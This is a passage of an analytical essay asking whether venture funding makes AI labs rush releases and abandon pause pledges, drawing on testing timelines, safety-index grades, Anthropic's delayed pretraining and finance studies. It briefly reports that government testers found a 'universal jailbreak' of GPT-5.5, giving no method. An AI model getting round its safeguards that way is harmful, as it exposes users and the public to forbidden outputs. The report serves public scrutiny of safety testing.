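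### How long OpenAI tested before release

Most of the public evidence on testing times concerns OpenAI. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had fitted the final safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its launch date. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testing had shrunk from months to days, in an article partly about o3. The table adds what is known about other models.

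| Model | Released | Testing beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months of safety work |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Final safety tests in about a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks for METR |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Britain's testers couldn't verify the final safeguards |

Some rows measure a company's own safety work and others measure outsiders' access, so they aren't directly comparable. Even so, they don't seem to show investor pressure steadily reducing the time for safety testing. OpenAI's funding rounds kept growing, but METR had longer with GPT-5, which came out after the $40 billion round, than some testers had with o3.

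GPT-4o is the clearest case of a rushed launch. OpenAI presented it the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests it chose the date with a competitor in mind. OpenAI also closed a record funding round five months later, and having a popular product probably helped. Neither newspaper identified an investor who had asked for shorter tests, so any link to funding is again inferred.

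The release of GPT-5.5 shows that more weeks before launch don't guarantee that safety testing will be finished. Britain's AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. It released the model even though the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

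Anthropic had a model with similar hacking ability that spring, Mythos, and restricted it to selected organisations. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public. Both companies depended heavily on outside investors but made opposite choices about similar capabilities within weeks of each other, so having investors can't by itself explain the difference.

Investors did not punish Anthropic for holding back, either. The week OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Transformer reported that Amazon was investing another $5 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more planned, and that Anthropic's shares were trading privately at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Sam Altman explained Anthropic's caution by saying that fear makes good marketing. He runs a rival company, so he has a motive to say this. But if he is right, investors sometimes reward a company for delaying a release,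 and critics of venture capital need to explain when that happens.

AI companies everywhere now release models at short intervals. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-6 in September, with GPT-5.6 Sol in between. Google, which pays for its models out of its parent company's revenue, has recently been faster. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, counted Gemini 4 Neon in November as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Some of these are variants of one another, and a small update needs less testing than a new model, so the count is a poor measure of how careful Google is. But it does show that a company can release at this pace without venture funding. Transformer noted that Google had also set up a "strike team" in the spring to catch up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools. Google's motive there is plainly competition.

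### Why companies withdrew their promises to pause

Investors are likely to dislike a promise to stop development more than any other commitment, because it could stop a company's growth for an unknown period. Anthropic had made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but version 3.0, published in February 2026, no longer commits the company to pause on its own.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the companies had made their commitments depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the measures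 might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

The usual defence for not stopping alone is that a laboratory that halts while its competitors continue will fall behind technically and commercially, and others will build the dangerous systems anyway. Fudan University summarises a report that makes this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they would support a pause if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together under terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that these proposals don't define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

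The companies' retreats from their promises are documented, as is the reason some of them gave, but pressure from investors is inferred. Anthropic raises money so often that almost any decision would fall close to a funding round, so the $30 billion round it announced in the month it dropped its promise is weak evidence of such pressure. Google DeepMind and Meta provide better evidence, because they retreated too and neither has to persuade a venture fund to pay for its next model. If venture money were the main cause, those two should have kept their promises longer than Anthropic and OpenAI did, and there is no clear sign that they did.

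But competition and funding are hard to separate completely. Falling behind commercially is worse for a company that must soon ask investors for billions than for one with a profitable search engine. Dario Amodei has said that many trillions of dollars of capital are lined up against him when he proposes even a slight slowdown. He has reason to know, but he didn't say how much of that capital belonged to his own investors rather than to rivals or chip companies.

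An agreement among AI companies to pause together would help separate the effect of competition from that of investor pressure, because it would remove most of the fear of being overtaken but not the need to satisfy investors. If investor-funded companies then looked for ways around the agreement more often than Google or Meta did, the case that funding speeds up releases would be much stronger.

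### Safety grades by source of money

The table uses the AI Safety Index for a rough comparison, grouping the index's nine companies by their main source of money at the time of the July 2026 grades. The grades are on a scale where 4 is an A.

| Company | Main source of money | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investors | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Outside investors | 2.28 |
| Z.ai | Outside investors, then a stock market listing | 0.88 |
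| xAI | Outside investors, then its parent, SpaceX | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Outside investors | 0.33 |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Alphabet | 2.01 |
| Meta | Its own advertising business | 1.32 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Its parent, Alibaba | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | The hedge fund of its founder | 0.47 |

The five companies that grew on outside investment average 1.36, and the other four average 1.17. If investors harmed safety, we would expect the first group to score lower. However, the gap is very weak evidence because it could easily have arisen by chance. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine scores into groups of five and four, 49 (39%) give the group of five at least as large a lead.

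The best and worst companies in the index are both investor-funded, so an outsider can infer very little about a company's grade from the fact that it has venture investors. DeepSeek received an F after operating for years without outside investors. In April 2026 it was raising outside money for the first time, according to Transformer, to stop its researchers leaving for competitors such as ByteDance and Tencent. In that case the threat of departures led the company to seek investors, whereas critics usually have the opposite order in mind.

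Release habits don't differ consistently by funding source either. Mistral and Z.ai publish model weights, and so do Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google were the two companies that skipped a safety report in the spring of 2025.

A comparison of nine companies is too small to rule out an effect. Nationality, size and wealth vary along with funding, and the three highest-scoring companies are also among the richest. Anthropic might have scored even higher with a patient owner, and Meta might have scored lower with an impatient one. The comparison does rule out the stronger claim that companies are reliably careless with venture funding and careful without it.

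### Anthropic's delayed training run

In late November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A company controlled by impatient investors would be unlikely to do this. Pretraining had been due to start in November, so Anthropic probably decided on the delay while it was preparing to list or very soon afterwards.

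Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as adding that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from training and running models to projects that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

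Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Both can be right, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic gives up and the forecasters were estimating what the world gains. Their estimate of two or three days is close to nothing, because rivals carry on when one company waits and Anthropic itself is continuing its smaller-scale research. Amodei's measure matters more for judging whether investors force companies to hurry, and the forecasters' matters more for judging whether the public is safer.

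There are several reasons not to make too much of the episode as evidence about investors:

- Investors had no power to stop it, since the founders control a majority of the votes. The delay shows what founders can do when they want to, which is a point in favour of Anthropic's structure. It reveals little about a startup whose investors hold vetoes.
- The delay affects training, and Anthropic's current products stayed on sale, so shareholders lost no revenue straight away.
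- The Center for AI Safety had publicly called Anthropic unsafe less than two weeks earlier. A visible sacrifice was a good answer to that charge.
- Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had earlier held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. That delay was longer than the one in 2026, and it held up an actual release. The decision was easier in some ways, though, because Anthropic's early investors included people who took extinction risks seriously and the company had far less revenue to lose.

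Anthropic had also slowed down temporarily during the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed that step but told Fortune (2026) that one-off decisions to slow down are not enough and that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". His objection applies to funding as well, because a delay that depends on the founders' judgement can end when they change their minds or run short of money. Still, the documented delays show that companies with investors do sometimes wait.

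### What finance research has measured

Researchers have measured the effect of financial pressure on safety much more precisely in other industries than in AI. Little of that work concerns venture capital, so it is better evidence about investors in general than about venture capitalists.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, studied injuries at workplaces owned by listed American companies. About one employee in 24 suffered an injury or illness in years when the company met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts, compared with one in 27 in other years, a difference of about 12%. The companies that met or only just beat forecasts had apparently increased workloads and cut spending that could wait. Managers under pressure to meet a forecast seem to save some of the money by spending less on safety.

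Research on private equity firms, which usually buy whole established companies, often with borrowed money, has produced two results that point in opposite directions. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) estimated that private equity ownership of American nursing homes raised deaths among short-stay Medicare patients by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined. The homes that private equity bought took in healthier patients, so a simple comparison would have hidden the harm. The study corrected for this by using how far patients lived from different homes. Distance affects which home patients go to but shouldn't otherwise affect whether they survive.

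In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, however, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found that workplace injury rates at listed companies fell by roughly 11% to 15% after private equity firms bought them. Buyouts of companies that were already private produced no such improvement, which suggests that workers benefited because their employers no longer faced stock market pressure for steady short-term profits.

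A plausible reason for the difference is who bears the loss when something goes wrong. An injured worker costs the employer money through insurance, lost time and hiring, so an owner who looks several years ahead has a reason to prevent injuries. A nursing home receives about the same payment for a frail patient whether the care is good or bad, and families find the quality hard to judge. Catastrophic harm from an AI model is more like poor nursing care, because most of the loss would fall on people outside the company, while a faulty product that drives away customers is more like a workplace injury.

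If Caskey and Ozel's result also applies to AI companies, Anthropic's listing could matter more than its years of venture funding. It now has to publish quarterly results, and analysts will forecast them. The founders' votes protect them from being replaced, but not from a falling share price or pressure from employees who own shares.

Nobody could detect an effect of this size among AI companies. Suppose companies without venture investors average one serious incident a year, and companies with them average 1.12. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 1,150 company-years of data in each group. Nine companies would take about 250 years to produce the total of 2,300.

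Studies of venture capital itself mostly concern speed and accounting. Hellmann and Puri (2000), in *The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy*, found that venture funding was associated with a significantly shorter time to market among 149 young Silicon Valley companies. This is the best evidence for the first half of the critics' argument. The study did not examine whether the faster companies tested less. Good investors also help startups hire and find customers, which would speed up a launch without making it more dangerous.

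In *Grandstanding in the Venture Capital Industry* (1996), Gompers found that companies backed by young venture firms were almost two years younger, on average, when they went public than those backed by established firms. He argued that new firms need an early success to attract money for their next fund. This is evidence that the way venture funds work has hurried companies into selling shares, but it doesn't cover product releases. In *Venture Capital and Corporate Governance in the Newly Public Firm* (2012), Hochberg found less manipulation of reported earnings at venture-backed companies than at similar newly listed ones. That counts against the view that venture investors generally teach companies to cut corners, although honest accounts don't prove that a product is safe.

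Drug development may be the nearest parallel to releasing an AI model, because companies decide at each stage whether a product is good enough to continue. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drug candidates at listed companies. Young companies that had never successfully developed a drug were more likely than established ones to move a candidate from the first stage of human trials to the second, and their candidates then did much worse. The pattern was stronger at young companies with plenty of cash, which is hard to explain by a desperate need for the next funding round. Guedj and Scharfstein attributed it to managers' reluctance to give up their only promising product, whereas managers at larger companies could drop a bad candidate and work on another. OpenAI and Anthropic also each earn most of their revenue from one family of models,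 and Google does not, so dependence on a single product could make them release faster even if their investors were patient.
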